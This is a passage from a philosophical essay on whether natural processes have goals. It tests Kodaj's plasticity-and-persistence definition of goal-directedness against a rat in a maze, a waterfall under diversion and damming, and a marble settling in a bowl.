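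Some versions of the action principle do without even the fixed endpoint, the part that looks most like a goal. *From Exact Space-Time Symmetry Conservation to Automatic Mesh Refinement* (2026) points out that someone predicting a particle's motion cannot know its final position in advance. The version in *Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems* fixes only the initial position and velocity. It uses two copies of the path and requires them to meet at the final time, without specifying where.

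McDonough answers that the equivalence works in both directions. If the path principle were more convenient, nobody would conclude that the mechanical explanation was fake. This shows that the equivalence does not rule out goals. The path principle often is more convenient, because it holds in the same form in any coordinates and brings several laws under one principle. But it could be useful merely because it summarises many small steps, so its usefulness is not evidence of a goal.

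### Constraints without goals

Richard Feynman asked how light could find the quickest path, and whether it smells the neighbouring ones. His formulation of quantum mechanics suggests an answer. It assigns every possible path a phase, an angle that depends on the path's action, and adds up the contributions of all the paths. Near a stationary path, the phases are almost the same and the contributions reinforce each other. Elsewhere they mostly cancel. This also explains why the stationary path can be a saddle point as well as a minimum, since the action is flat at both.

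Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that this explanation completely defeats the teleological interpretation of least action. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, disagrees. He argues that a principle that follows from a deeper theory may still describe something real, and that Feynman's sum over paths is not an ordinary causal mechanism. He adds that the agreement between the two theories does not determine which explains which. This last point seems weaker, because quantum theory also covers cases in which the classical principle fails. Glick replies that least action is more general in another way, because it fits many different laws of motion.

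But Glick does not conclude that nature has goals. A stationary action is not the best action in any obvious sense, and we assume the end of the path; the system isn't trying to reach it. Any goal would have to be a feature of the whole history, not a later state. He suggests that least action is instead a constraint, as the philosopher Marc Lange uses the term. A constraint, such as the conservation of energy, limits what the more specific laws could be and would still have held if those laws had been different. Such explanations are not causal, but they aren't teleological in the usual sense either. Glick thinks Fermat's principle has a better claim to pick out the best path because light always takes the quickest one, but light in the round room doesn't always do so.

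Brock and Kampourakis (2022), in *A Justification of Legitimate Teleological Explanations in Physics Education*, also start from Lange's constraints, but they defend "constraint teleology" in the classroom. Their disagreement with Glick is partly verbal. They call any explanation that cites an end state teleological, whether or not there is a purpose, and they assume that every legitimate example can be restated without the teleology. For an explanation to be legitimate, they require that it reflect the real causes and that the constraint be necessary enough to hold across a wide range of circumstances.

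Brock and Kampourakis accept the explanation that a compact star shrinks to minimise its total energy. They reject the explanation that a heated gas expands to keep its pressure constant, because a gas need not keep its pressure constant. But a star need not minimise its energy either. It settles into a lower-energy state only if it can shed the surplus, for example as radiation. By their own test, it is hard to see why the first explanation is acceptable and the second is not.

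## A rat in a maze: goals as plastic and persistent dispositions

A rat looking for food in a maze takes wrong turns, stops to wash and seldom follows the shortest route, but few people doubt that it has a goal. This is a problem for any definition that requires a thing to take the best path. In an older family of definitions, efficiency doesn't matter, and the test is whether the rat would still get to the food if conditions were different.

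Richard Braithwaite, a British philosopher of science, proposed a definition of this kind in *Teleological Explanation* (1947), his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. He relied on plasticity, and he allowed the starting conditions to vary in the animal's surroundings as well as its position. He called the full range of conditions in which behaviour ends at the goal "variancy". Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, places Braithwaite among the theorists who accepted that goals occur in nature but thought they consist only in a mechanism behaving in a complex and adaptable way.

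Ernest Nagel, who shared this aim, also required persistence. He meant persistence through disturbances inside a system as well as outside it, so a rat that hurts a paw and limps the rest of the way is persistent too. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates the approach with mammals' blood, which is about 90 per cent water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, which together restore the level.

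Such definitions were popular in the 1950s and then fell out of fashion. Kodaj revives them, taking plasticity from Braithwaite and persistence from Nagel. Under his definition (T), *x*'s goal is to reach state G if and only if *x* has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G. "Reach" suits a rat better than it suits blood, which is usually in its goal state already, but "reach or return to" would cover both.

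### Changing the maze

Suppose a maze has four entrances and food at its centre that a rat can smell. Putting the rat in at each entrance in turn tests for plasticity. If it finds the food from the north entrance but only scratches its ear at the other three, then in Kodaj's view it is not directed at feeding. Closing a passage the rat is about to take, or putting hurdles in its way, tests for persistence. A rat that stops at a hurdle it could easily climb is probably not hungry.

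Only some objects in the maze test the rat's persistence. Tugby defines a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome if the system did nothing to compensate, so a pebble that the rat would have missed anyway does not count. Persistence also has limits. If someone seals the food in a steel box, the rat's failure to reach it is no evidence that it wasn't trying.

Kodaj thinks that nothing could have a goal without being plastic and persistent about it. An example that Tugby takes from Lowell Nissen, an earlier critic of Nagel, makes this less obvious. Someone wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. This person has a goal but is easily put off. (T) is compatible with this case if a little persistence is enough, such as trying a second key if the first one stuck. Someone who would give up at any difficulty is a harder case, but perhaps this person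 only hopes the door will open.

### Why a detour is better evidence

The rat is one metre from the food, in a straight corridor, when someone lowers a door in front of it. The only other route goes two metres back along the corridor and then around. For four seconds the rat moves away from the food, until it is three metres from it. Under the Hawthorne–Nolan principle, the rat would do better to stay at the door, as a rock stays in a bucket. The detour is then evidence against the food being its goal, whereas under (T) it is the clearest sign that the food is its goal.

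(T) seems right about this. While the corridor is open, the rat would run towards the food if it sought the food, but also if it just took whichever step made the smell stronger, or if it ran straight ahead out of fright. Closing the door distinguishes between these explanations. A rat that followed the smell step by step would press up against the door and stay there, much as a marble rolling down a bowl would stop at a barrier, while a rat that sought the food would turn round. An observation supports an explanation only if the rival explanations make it less likely, so walking away from the food can be better evidence that the rat seeks it than walking towards it.

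One step backwards proves little, however, because a rat wandering aimlessly also walks away from food. Suppose the rat knows the maze, and the long way round has four junctions, each with three exits, only one of which leads on to the food. A rat choosing at random would get all four right about once in 81 attempts, so a rat that does so on its first attempt is probably not wandering. It might have learned the long route as a fixed series of turns, which one can check by reopening the door and seeing whether the rat goes back to the short route. Moving the food to a corner would show whether the rat was seeking the food or the centre of the maze.

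### Counting starting points

Andrew Woodfield objected in his 1976 book *Teleology* that any process looks plastic if one describes its beginning more finely than its end. To illustrate this, Kodaj imagines a defective rat that finds the food from one starting state and wanders aimlessly from hundreds of others. The rat also finds the food from a starting state that differs from the first by a single molecule. One could list millions of such states that all lead to the one end, "the rat gets the food".

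Kodaj replies that we must describe the start and the end at the same level of detail. This stops the trick, because if a difference of one molecule makes two starting states, it also makes two end states, and the many starting states no longer lead to a single end state.

But the reply is incomplete, because a healthy rat fails the test at that level too. Its molecules are arranged differently after a run from the north than after a run from the south. Plasticity appears only in a coarser description, in terms of entrances and metres, and the rule about equal detail does not select that description. The rule also does not prevent all padding of the list, because at a scale of centimetres the defective rat has a dozen successful starting points within a single doorway.

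Measuring how far apart the starting points are would be better than counting them. If entrances at least three metres apart all lead to within five centimetres of the food, the end points are at most ten centimetres apart, so the differences shrink at least thirtyfold. If two starts a molecule apart lead to two ends a molecule apart, the difference does not shrink at all. Kodaj's requirement of a "wide variety" of starting points suggests a measure of this kind. In a maze, we can measure the distances with a ruler. For wars and embryos, measuring how far apart two starting points are is about as hard as measuring the distance from an end was under the Hawthorne–Nolan principle.

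### What always accompanies the goal

Israel Scheffler raised what he called the difficulty of multiple goals. As Kodaj presents it, if some event always accompanies the goal, then anything plastic and persistent towards the goal is also plastic and persistent towards that event, so (T) counts a by-product as a goal. Suppose a rat always touches the food with its snout before eating and always defecates afterwards. Kodaj replies that touching the food is plausibly part of the goal. Defecating is not, but an experimenter could prevent it without stopping the rat from getting its food.

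That reply needs another step, because the experiment shows only that the two events are distinct, while (T) depends on whether the rat would try to bring about the missing one. Footprints are a clearer example than defecation, since an animal that could not defecate probably would try to. A rat on sawdust always leaves footprints beside its food, but if someone lays a hard floor, it eats as before and does not look for softer ground. It has no persistent disposition to leave footprints, so (T) correctly excludes them.

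Some by-products cannot be removed in this way. For example, a rat can't eat a biscuit without destroying it. In such cases, one can instead block the goal and leave the by-product within reach. One could put the biscuit behind a mesh, where the rat cannot eat it but can push it down a drain. A rat whose goal was to destroy the biscuit would push it. If the rat keeps trying to pull the biscuit out, it is not persistent towards destroying it, and (T) again gives the right answer.

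This leaves accompaniments that are present whatever the rat does, such as the tiny gravitational pull of the food on its body. Kodaj treats these as background conditions that we should disregard. Otherwise, he argues, a fragile wine glass would also have a disposition for its fragments to attract one another. He admits that it is far from obvious how to state the exclusion precisely, but thinks the problem affects theories of dispositions in general. The exclusion seems fair, because a condition that holds in every situation cannot help to distinguish one goal from another, so leaving it out does not weaken (T).

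Tugby uses the same name for a different problem, from Scheffler's 1963 book *The Anatomy of Inquiry*. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Since the cat catches nothing, its actual behaviour does not reveal whether it was after a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream. Considering what the cat would have done does not settle the question either, because it would have caught a mouse if one had appeared but would also have gone for a bowl of cream.

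The statement about the mouse can also be false even though the cat is after one. Tugby imagines an owner who would offer the cat salmon the moment a mouse appeared, so that the cat would lose interest in the mouse. One could add the condition that no obstacle is present, which is the kind of condition Woodfield considered. But if "obstacle" means anything that would prevent the catch, the statement says only that the cat would have caught the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat and even of inanimate objects such as bricks.

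(T) avoids the problem of the salmon because it uses the notion of a disposition without defining it by what would happen. A cat can be disposed to catch mice even if its owner has salmon ready. Similarly, in an example from the philosopher C. B. Martin, a wire is live even if a device would cut the power as soon as a conductor touched it. The cream is a harder problem, because the cat has a plastic and persistent disposition towards mice and another towards cream, so (T) gives it both goals without determining which of them this crouch serves. If someone bricks up the hole and the cat moves to another hole rather than to the kitchen, it was presumably after a mouse. To use this evidence, (T) would need a further clause about what makes a piece of behaviour serve one of an animal's goals rather than another.

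### Goals that do not reduce to anything else

Physicalists, who hold that everything is ultimately physical, can accept (T). It is compatible with a purely chemical account of rats, and the biologist Daniel McShea and his co-workers use plasticity and persistence in reductive theories. But Kodaj wants to know what science is supposed to have abolished, so he needs to define something that physicalists would say does not exist. He criticises a 2020 paper on biology teaching, which urges teachers to correct students' belief in "ontological teleology", for describing that belief too vaguely to be intelligible. With a clear definition, he argues, teachers could explain why scientists think nature contains no such thing.

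His stronger definition, (ST), therefore keeps the condition in (T) as clause (i) and adds clause (ii), that the disposition is not reducible to the properties of the thing's parts or of things distinct from it. A goal that meets both clauses is "spooky".

"Reducible" here concerns what exists, not what anyone can describe or work out. Air molecules, positioned and moving as they are, are enough for there to be a storm, even though nobody can forecast one three months ahead from their positions or replace the word "storm" with a list of them. In the same sense, a rat's disposition to reach food is reducible if its cells, arranged and connected as they are, are enough for the rat to have it. The connections have to count among the properties of the parts. Otherwise every clock would have an irreducible disposition to keep time, since no single gear keeps time by itself.

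A power can depend on a system's parts without being reducible to them. As Tugby points out, lower-level powers may ground a power, meaning that it exists because of them, and it may still be something over and above them. Evidence that a rat cannot find food without a working brain therefore does not settle whether the rat's disposition meets clause (ii).

The part of the clause about distinct things deals with goals that come from outside. When a dog drives a flock of sheep into a pen, the sheep get there from all over the field and return to their course when they stray, but only because of the dog. Kodaj requires in any case that a thing's directedness belong to its nature. He says that a television set fails this requirement, while a plant could very well meet it.

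Kodaj also considers an extreme case in which the disposition does not reduce even to the rat's other properties. The rat would tend to reach the food from the north, from the south, past a door and over a hurdle, and these tendencies would have nothing in common except the food. He infers that the goal would then help explain everything the rat does to reach it, and he counts this in favour of (ST). The inference seems too quick. Breaking distinguishes fragility from, say, elasticity, but a glass is not fragile *because of* a breaking that may never happen. Similarly, the food could identify the rat's disposition without explaining it.

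### What strong emergence would require

Kodaj thinks that spooky goals may be real. He argues that (ST) implies that organisms, minds or societies have spooky goals if they behave in a persistently plastic way and are strongly emergent, meaning that they have powers that their parts, the arrangement of those parts and the laws governing them do not together fix. He thinks arguments for both conditions are not hard to find.

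The two conditions are not quite enough, because (ST) also requires the disposition to reach the goal to be emergent itself. An animal might have one strongly emergent feature, such as the capacity to feel pain, even though its ability to get round a closed door comes entirely from its cells.

The most direct evidence against physicalism would be parts that behave differently in the whole than the laws for those parts imply. Suppose physiologists had a complete account of a rat's cells and surroundings, and it implied that the rat would stay at the closed door. If the rat went around the door, and its cells departed from the account in just the ways needed to reach the food, physicalists would struggle to explain it. If the account were incomplete, the same wrong prediction would be much weaker evidence, since the missing details might explain it.

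Kodaj also says that supporters of spooky teleology would make a good start by showing that reductive projects like McShea's fail. How much this would help them depends on how the projects fail. The cat and salmon examples show that it is hard to *define* having a goal in terms of what would happen, but not that a cat's disposition to catch mice is anything more than its cells at work.

### Having a goal and having an irreducible one

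Under (T), a thing can have a goal whether or not its disposition is reducible. If physiologists one day traced every turn the rat makes to its nerve cells, they would have explained how it seeks food, and it would still be seeking food. Irreducibility also isn't enough to make a disposition a goal. An electron's disposition to repel other electrons is about as basic as anything in physics, yet Kodaj denies that the electron strives to repel them.

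The extra clause in (ST) does not help explain how rats differ from waterfalls. It excludes the waterfall, because the water's descent reduces to gravity and the shape of the ground, but if physicalists are right about animals, it excludes the rat too. If the rat has a goal and the water does not, the difference must lie in clause (i), in how each responds when something changes its starting point or blocks its path.

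## The waterfall: the objection and the reply

Right after defining an irreducible goal in (ST), Kodaj reports an objection from one of the journal's reviewers. The reviewer thought (ST) was not very different from "minimum energy" conceptions such as Hawthorne and Nolan's, and asked why we should regard the processes it covers as goal-directed at all. "By these lights", the reviewer wrote, "even a waterfall would be goal-directed", although the pool at the bottom is certainly not "directing" the water into it.

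Kodaj says that (ST) is not a minimum-energy principle, because it does not mention energy and because it allows a thing to have a goal while taking a path that no least-action law would pick out. His example is a military commander who wins a battle but loses more soldiers than an ideal commander would have. He also replies that the waterfall is neither plastic nor persistent. If someone diverts the river at its origin, it will not curve back to form a waterfall at the same cliff. If someone builds a dam at the cliff, the water will not flow around it to reach the pond.

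Excluding the waterfall by the irreducibility clause of (ST) alone would not have helped Kodaj much, because if falling water met the other clause, it would still have a goal on his account, though one that physicalists could accept. So the reply has to rest on how the water responds to the diversion and the dam.

Kodaj deals with each test in one sentence, and neither he nor the reviewer describes a particular waterfall. Working through an example shows that the reply is correct for only some waterfalls.

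### Fifty metres of falling water

Suppose a river flows horizontally off a cliff at two metres per second and falls 50 metres into a pool. If we ignore air resistance, the fall takes √(2 × 50 / 9.8) seconds, or about 3.2 seconds. The water travels 6.4 metres outwards and hits the pool at about 31 metres per second. The table gives the energy of one kilogram of water, in joules, as it falls.

| Where the water is | Potential energy | Energy of motion | Heat | Total |
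|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the lip | 490 | 2 | 0 | 492 |
| Halfway down | 245 | 247 | 0 | 492 |
| Just above the pool | 0 | 492 | 0 | 492 |
| At rest in the pool | 0 | 0 | 492 | 492 |

Heating a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,190 joules, so the fall warms the water by about 0.12 degrees. In an 1845 letter, *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, the physicist James Joule invited readers in Wales and Scotland to test his theory by measuring the temperature at the top and bottom of a cascade. He predicted that Niagara's fall of 160 feet (almost 50 metres) would warm its water by about a fifth of a degree Fahrenheit (0.11 degrees Celsius).

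Total energy never changes, so "minimum energy" cannot refer to it. Only the potential energy falls, and it reaches its minimum when the water is moving fastest. The water comes to rest at the bottom because splashing and friction turn its motion into heat.

The splashing matters for Kodaj's first reply. Two drops that leave the lip at one and three metres per second land more than six metres apart and with different energies. A few minutes later both are drifting about in the same pool, and nothing in their motion reveals which was the faster. Dissipation has removed the difference between their starting conditions, and reaching the same state from different starting conditions is plasticity. Things that settle at an energy minimum will therefore often meet half of Kodaj's definition, even though the definition never mentions energy. (The Hawthorne–Nolan principle does not mention energy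 either, so the missing word can't be what separates it from (ST).)

The example of the inefficient commander is better, because it shows that (ST) does not require efficiency. But it shows only that (ST) includes some things that minimum-energy conceptions leave out. The reviewer worried that (ST) might include things it shouldn't, which the example does not address.

### Two readings of "the relevant constraints"

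The reviewer's grouping suggests that the Hawthorne–Nolan principle would count the waterfall as goal-directed, but that depends on which constraints limit the water's alternative paths.

If the constraints include all the laws of physics and the water's present velocity, water at the lip can follow only one path. Like the falling rock, it then satisfies the principle trivially, whatever goal we assign to it, so satisfying the principle doesn't show that the pool is its goal.

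Suppose instead that the only constraints are solid obstacles and a speed limit, set at each height to the speed of real water there. The water could turn at the lip and head straight down. In the first tenth of a second, it would drop 25 centimetres, whereas real water drops five. It would reach the pool in 3.0 seconds instead of 3.2. Real water therefore breaks the principle, and the waterfall does not count as goal-directed. The river above the fall breaks it too, for example where an eddy behind a boulder carries water back upstream.

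So one reading makes the principle empty and the other makes it false of water. A reading between the two, which neither Kodaj nor the reviewer considers, suits the objection better. On this reading, the constraints include the water's present velocity and a limit on how quickly that velocity can change, 9.8 metres per second every second, in any direction. They leave out gravity itself, so the water could in principle accelerate sideways or upwards. The water then loses height fastest by accelerating straight down at the full rate, which is how water in the air really moves. Falling water therefore satisfies the principle with lower ground as its end, and its path does better than the others the constraints allow.

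The water still does not satisfy the principle if its end is the place where it lands. That place is 6.4 metres out from the lip and 50 metres down, so the water would get closer to it sooner by accelerating at about seven degrees from vertical. On this reading, the water is heading down but not for the pool. The reading is also rather contrived, since it includes the strength of gravity but leaves out gravity itself. If the limit were any higher, real water would again fail to satisfy the principle.

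### Diverting the river

Kodaj's diversion test has a real counterpart in San Rafael, which was Ecuador's tallest waterfall until 2020. The Coca River flowed over a natural dam of volcanic rock there. PreventionWeb's *Waterfall lost and river found* describes how it dropped about 150 metres into a basin and ran another 400 miles to the Amazon. According to the US Geological Survey, a large sinkhole formed just upstream of the waterfall over several months. On 2 February 2020 the river re-routed through the sinkhole, undercutting the rock dam, which collapsed the following year.

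Just as Kodaj would have predicted, the river did not curve back to the cliff. It is not rebuilding the waterfall either. *Major fluvial erosion and a 500-Mt sediment pulse triggered by lava-dam failure* (Barrera Crespo, Espinoza Giron and colleagues, 2024) describes the river as evolving towards a new equilibrium grade, roughly a slope at which it would neither cut into its bed nor build it up. The erosion moved almost 13 kilometres upstream in three years. If the landscape is settling towards any state, that state does not include the old waterfall.

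But the water took a different way down and continued along the Coca valley below the old fall, toward the Amazon. Kodaj's test is whether a diverted river would form a waterfall at the same cliff, but the end the reviewer mentioned was the pool, and the cliff is part of the route. A rat that reaches its food by a different corridor is just as directed at the food, so a river's failure to return to a cliff is not by itself evidence that it has no goal.

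The size of the change also matters, because Kodaj's definition of plasticity covers only *moderate* changes to the starting point. Sending a river into another valley is not obviously moderate, and a rat would also fail to reach the food in the maze if someone carried it out of the building. Smaller changes don't stop the water from reaching the pool. Suppose the land that drains to the waterfall is 20 kilometres across and the pool is 20 metres across. Apart from what evaporates or soaks away, rain that falls at opposite edges of this land all passes through the pool, so water that starts 20 kilometres apart comes within 20 metres, a thousandfold reduction. The reduction for the rat in the maze with four entrances was about thirtyfold.

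Kodaj's claim that waterfalls are not plastic seems wrong if the end is the pool and the starting points are places upstream. He could reply that he meant the final state to include the river's whole course, including the cliff. Then the river would not be plastic, but he would have to treat the rat the same way, and the rat's whole course differs every time it runs the maze.

### Damming the river

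If the waterfall is plastic after all, it matters a lot whether it is persistent. In June 1969 the US Army Corps of Engineers finished a temporary dam above the American Falls at Niagara so that geologists could survey the rock. Souder (2019), in *Buffalo District recalls the dewatering of the American Falls*, says the dam sent the water over the neighbouring Horseshoe Falls instead. Howard (2016), in *Niagara Falls in 1969 after engineers rerouted the flow of water*, puts the flow at 60,000 gallons a second and says the water also went to a power station. The Corps removed the dam that November, and the American Falls returned to their previous state.

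For five months, then, the water did not reach the foot of the American Falls, but it still reached the lower Niagara River, into which both falls drop. Souder notes that water diverted upstream for hydropower also ends up there. Kodaj's prediction is correct if the end is the heap of broken rock under the American Falls and incorrect if it is the river below.

As a simpler example, suppose someone builds a dam 12 metres high across the lip of the 50-metre fall. The river brings five cubic metres of water a second. The valley behind the dam has steep sides, a flat floor of 200,000 square metres, and a gap in one side eight metres above the lip. Filling the valley to the gap takes 1.6 million cubic metres of water, which the river supplies in a little under four days. No water gets past until the level reaches the gap, and then it spills through as fast as the river brings it, so the level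 stops rising.

Where the water goes next depends on the land outside the gap. If the ground there slopes round into the gorge below the cliff, the water flows around the dam and reaches the pool, contrary to what Kodaj says. If the ground slopes into the next valley, the water never reaches this pool. If there were no gap, the water would rise four metres more, run over the top of the wall and land in the pool as before. So Kodaj's dam permanently keeps water out of the pool only in some valleys.

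The water does not compare gaps, though it may seem to search for the lowest one. The rising surface reaches a gap at eight metres before it reaches one at eleven, and then stops rising. Hydrologists can predict this from a map of heights. *Parallel Priority-Flood Depression Filling For Trillion Cell Digital Elevation Models* (2016) describes a program that does so. Wherever two watersheds touch, it takes the height of the higher of the two neighbouring squares of ground, because water would have to top that one, and it keeps the lowest of these heights. If the heights along a ridge are 11, 8 and 12 metres, the water spills at eight. *1D and 2D Flow Routing on a Terrain* (2020) also works out the timing. It adds the rain that lands in each hollow to the water that runs in from outside, which determines which hollow fills first and starts to spill into its neighbour. The calculations use heights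 and flows, and neither requires anyone to know where the water will finally end up.

The spill also resembles the detour of a rat that walks away from its food to get round a closed door, in that the water's surface rises from 50 metres above the pool to 58 while the valley fills. But the rat gets further from its food, whereas the river as a whole loses height throughout. The surface rises because more water arrives from ground upstream that is already higher than the gap, and this water only has to run down to the lake and out.

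If the river dries up when the lake is five metres deep, a million cubic metres of water stay behind the wall, three metres below the gap. This water can't get round the wall unless more water comes, whereas a single rat can get round a door by itself. Kodaj's definition is about the disposition of some thing *x*, but he and the reviewer speak of "waterfall", "river" and "water" without saying which of them *x* is. A given body of water gets stuck at the first obstacle it can't run around or over, while a river, if we count its supply as part of it, gets past many obstacles by filling up behind them.

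One could object that a rat needs supplies too, since a starving rat would also stop at the door. That is true, but food gives the rat the energy to do something different when it meets a door, whereas more water only raises the level until the water can run downhill by a new route.

### This pool or any lower place

The test results depend on whether we take the water's goal to be this particular pool or any place lower than where the water is now. The table shows the results for the 50-metre fall under each goal.

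| Change | Does the water reach this pool? | Does it reach ground lower than the lip? |
|---|---|---|
| The rain falls on another hillside in the same drainage basin | Yes | Yes |
| Someone diverts the river into another valley | No | Yes |
| Someone dams the lip, and the lowest gap leads back to the gorge | Yes, after four days | Yes, after four days |
| Someone dams the lip, and the lowest gap leads to the next valley | No | Yes, after four days |
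| The river dries up while the lake behind the dam is still filling | No | No |

Kodaj's reply works best if the goal is this pool. A critic pressing the reviewer's objection should choose lower ground as the goal, since the water seems both plastic and fairly persistent in reaching it. The exchange in Kodaj's paper stops before either side has to specify the goal, but Kodaj could respond in several ways.

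He could say that the critic changes the goal to fit the obstacle. The goal at first appeared to be the pool, but when the water went into the next valley, the critic said that the goal was really lower ground. Choosing the goal after seeing the result makes success far too easy, because a stray bullet's goal could then be wherever it stopped. By contrast, when someone closes a door in the maze, the food remains the rat's goal even if the rat never reaches it.

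This complaint has some force, but the critic can avoid it by naming lower ground as the goal in advance. A goal isn't illegitimate just because it is broad. A hungry rat is presumably after food rather than one particular crumb, and it carries on if someone swaps the crumb for another.

Kodaj has a second answer in his reply to Woodfield, that we must not describe the beginning of a process more finely than its end. The critic seems to do this by listing thousands of starting points, down to the hillside where each shower fell, but grouping every lake, marsh and riverbed below them as "lower ground". If we describe the beginning equally coarsely, there is only one starting point, "higher ground", and without a variety of starting points the water can't count as plastic. The critic could say that only height matters and compare heights at both ends. That would be fair, but it makes water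 plastic only where the final heights are close together, as when several streams run into one lake.

A third answer is that water cannot always reach lower ground, because some hollows have no way out. Barnes, Lehman and Mulla (2015), in *Priority-Flood*, define a depression as an inward-draining region without an outlet, and explain that a computer model can deal with one by breaching its wall or filling it. Real water likewise gets out only after the wall is breached or the hollow fills. A kilogram of water in a hollow three metres deep, on a hill 500 metres above the sea, would need 29 joules to reach the rim and would then release 4,900 joules running down to the sea. It stays in the hollow anyway, whereas a rat in a shallow pit would climb out to reach food on the other side.

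Even a steady supply of water does not always carry it over a barrier to lower ground. The Great Salt Lake in Utah lies about 1,280 metres above sea level and has no outlet. Rivers flow into it every year, but evaporation keeps it from filling to the rim of its basin. If the water's goal were to get as low as possible, it would have to cross the rim, and it does nothing to get there.

The critic might answer that this is unfair to the water. A rat that fails to get through a steel box may still want the food inside, and water can no more climb out of a hollow than a rat can chew through steel. A fair test of persistence should use obstacles that the thing could get past. For such a test, suppose the valley behind the dam has two wide gaps, one eight metres up that leads into the next valley, and one 8.2 metres up that leads back to the gorge and the pool. The river brings enough water to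 reach either gap, but the water spills through the lower one, so the level stops rising and nothing reaches the pool. A rat that has learned a maze, by contrast, will walk past an easy opening to reach a slightly harder one that leads to food.

The same test works for lower ground. If the lower gap leads to a large closed hollow in a dry country and the higher gap leads to the sea, the water goes into the hollow and evaporates there. It takes the lower gap whatever lies beyond, so neither the pool nor the sea affects its route. This seems to be the best defence of Kodaj's verdict, better than the single dam he describes. It works even in a valley where the lowest gap happens to lead back to the pool. The water gets round the dam there only because of the shape of the land, and lowering the other gap by half a metre would send it away from the pool.

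A critic could still reply that the water's goal is the lowest place it can reach without first going uphill, which covers the pool, the next valley and every closed hollow. But then the water could never fail, because wherever it stopped would count as its goal. The same problem arose with the ray of light whose supposed goal was "reaching its endpoint by the easiest path". Some description of this kind fits everything, including the rat, which always ends up wherever its muscles carry it. But the rat also has an end it could fail to reach, the food, and it changes what it does to get there.

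### What "directing" adds

The reviewer's remark about the pool also raises the question of whether a process can have a goal only if something directs it, however reliably it reaches its end point. Kodaj does not discuss direction. He replies that water's arrival is not reliable in the right way. Someone who holds that direction is a separate requirement could accept this and look for a more reliable process than a waterfall as a counterexample.

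The pool doesn't direct the water in the most literal sense, because it doesn't affect the water on its way down. If someone drained the pool, the water would follow the same curve for the same 3.2 seconds and land on bare rock. The food does affect the rat, since a rat that can smell the food will turn if someone moves the food.

However, it is too strong to require in general that the goal itself direct the process. The food can steer the rat because it is already in the maze, giving off a smell. A birth that has not happened yet can't steer the growth of a foetus this way. Kodaj rejects backwards causation, so he can agree that the pool does not direct the water and add that no goal directs a process from the future. Whatever directs the process has to be in the thing itself while the process is going on.

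The water's arrival at the pool would not count as persistence if it depended on something external. Suppose an engineer promises to blow up any dam that anyone builds at the lip. The water would then still reach the pool if there were a dam, but it is no more persistent than before, and any goal belongs to the engineer. Tugby argues that attempts to define goals by what would happen under different conditions closely parallel attempts to define dispositions that way, and the engineer example is a problem for both. What the water would do if dammed or diverted is evidence about its disposition, but is not the disposition itself.

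Direction may also require a standard by which a process can go wrong. An accident that stops a foetus from developing makes the development fail, whereas a dammed river does not seem to have failed at anything. The philosopher Alexander Pruss disagrees with this distinction. In *Panteleology*, Pruss (2022) considers the view that every substance aims at some end, and traces some of the resistance to it to the thought that lifeless things "just do what they do" and so cannot fail. He thinks they can, and gives the example of a miracle in which an unsupported rock does not fall.

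It does seem natural to say that such a rock has failed to fall, but its failure is of a different kind from the foetus's. The rock fails by not behaving as rocks do, while every cell of the foetus may have behaved normally until the accident. Dammed water still behaves as water does, so it doesn't fail as the rock does. If Pruss is right, the example shows only that water can fail to run downhill, which would take a miracle. He would need a further argument to show that water has the goal of reaching the pool and so fails whenever it doesn't get there.

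In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that the norms by which an organism's behaviour can be right or wrong come from the way it maintains itself. In their account, a goal is a "second-order constraint", a temporary attractor in the field of an organism's sensing and moving. It belongs to a network of means and ends that connects what the animal is doing now with keeping itself alive. A rat on its way to food fits this description. The pool below the waterfall is also an attractor, but the water does not need to be there and is no worse off when a dam keeps it out.

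## A marble in a bowl and a pendulum: the equilibrium problem

A marble released anywhere on the side of a smooth bowl ends up at the bottom. If someone nudges it, it rolls back and settles there again. A pendulum pushed aside by a gust of wind swings for a while and then hangs straight down. These cases are harder for a definition like Kodaj's than the waterfall is, because each has a clear end state.

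Bedau calls the marble, the pendulum and water flowing downhill equilibrium systems, meaning systems that tend towards some steady state. In his account, deflecting forces, such as the gust, push a system away from its steady state, and restoring forces, such as gravity, bring it back. The marble seems both plastic and persistent, since gravity brings it back from any side of the bowl and after any gentle nudge, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

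The equilibrium problem, as Bedau states it, is to find a condition that excludes the marble and the pendulum without excluding equilibrium systems that are genuinely goal-directed. He counts the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water as one such system.

One could instead accept that marbles have goals. Ernest Nagel rejected this because "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that faulty systems would have the wrong goals. Suppose a disease makes an animal's kidneys hold its blood at 93 per cent water instead of 90, and return it to 93 after every drink. If plasticity and persistence were enough, 93 per cent would be the system's goal, and we could not say the system was failing to reach 90.

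Bedau also includes a pendulum without friction, whose steady state is regular swinging. This example seems mistaken, because a push makes such a pendulum swing more widely forever, with no return to any particular swing. A spring-driven clock's pendulum would have been a better example, because it does return to its usual swing.

### A quantity that only falls

Close to the bottom of a round bowl, the slope pushes a marble back with a force proportional to its distance *x* from the bottom. Suppose that friction opposes its motion with a force proportional to its velocity *v*. If we ignore the marble's spin, Newton's law gives

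m dv/dt = −kx − cv

where *m* is the marble's mass, *k* measures how strongly the slope pushes back and *c* measures the friction. The marble's mechanical energy is its energy of motion plus its potential energy:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

This changes at the rate mv(dv/dt) + kxv. Replacing m dv/dt with −kx − cv makes the terms in kxv cancel, which leaves

dE/dt = −cv²

Since a square cannot be negative, the energy never rises. If the bowl curves like a sphere with a radius of 9.8 centimetres, the marble rolls across and back about every 0.63 seconds. If *c* divided by *m* is one per second, the marble loses about 63 per cent of its energy each second. After ten seconds, a marble that started two centimetres from the middle rolls about 0.13 millimetres to either side of the middle.

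The potential energy does not fall steadily, because it rises each time the marble climbs the far side. The total energy stops falling for an instant whenever the marble turns round, because *v* is zero there. By LaSalle's invariance principle, which *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics* describes, a system like this can settle only where it could remain while the total energy stays constant. The marble cannot settle at a turning point partway up, because the slope starts it moving again.

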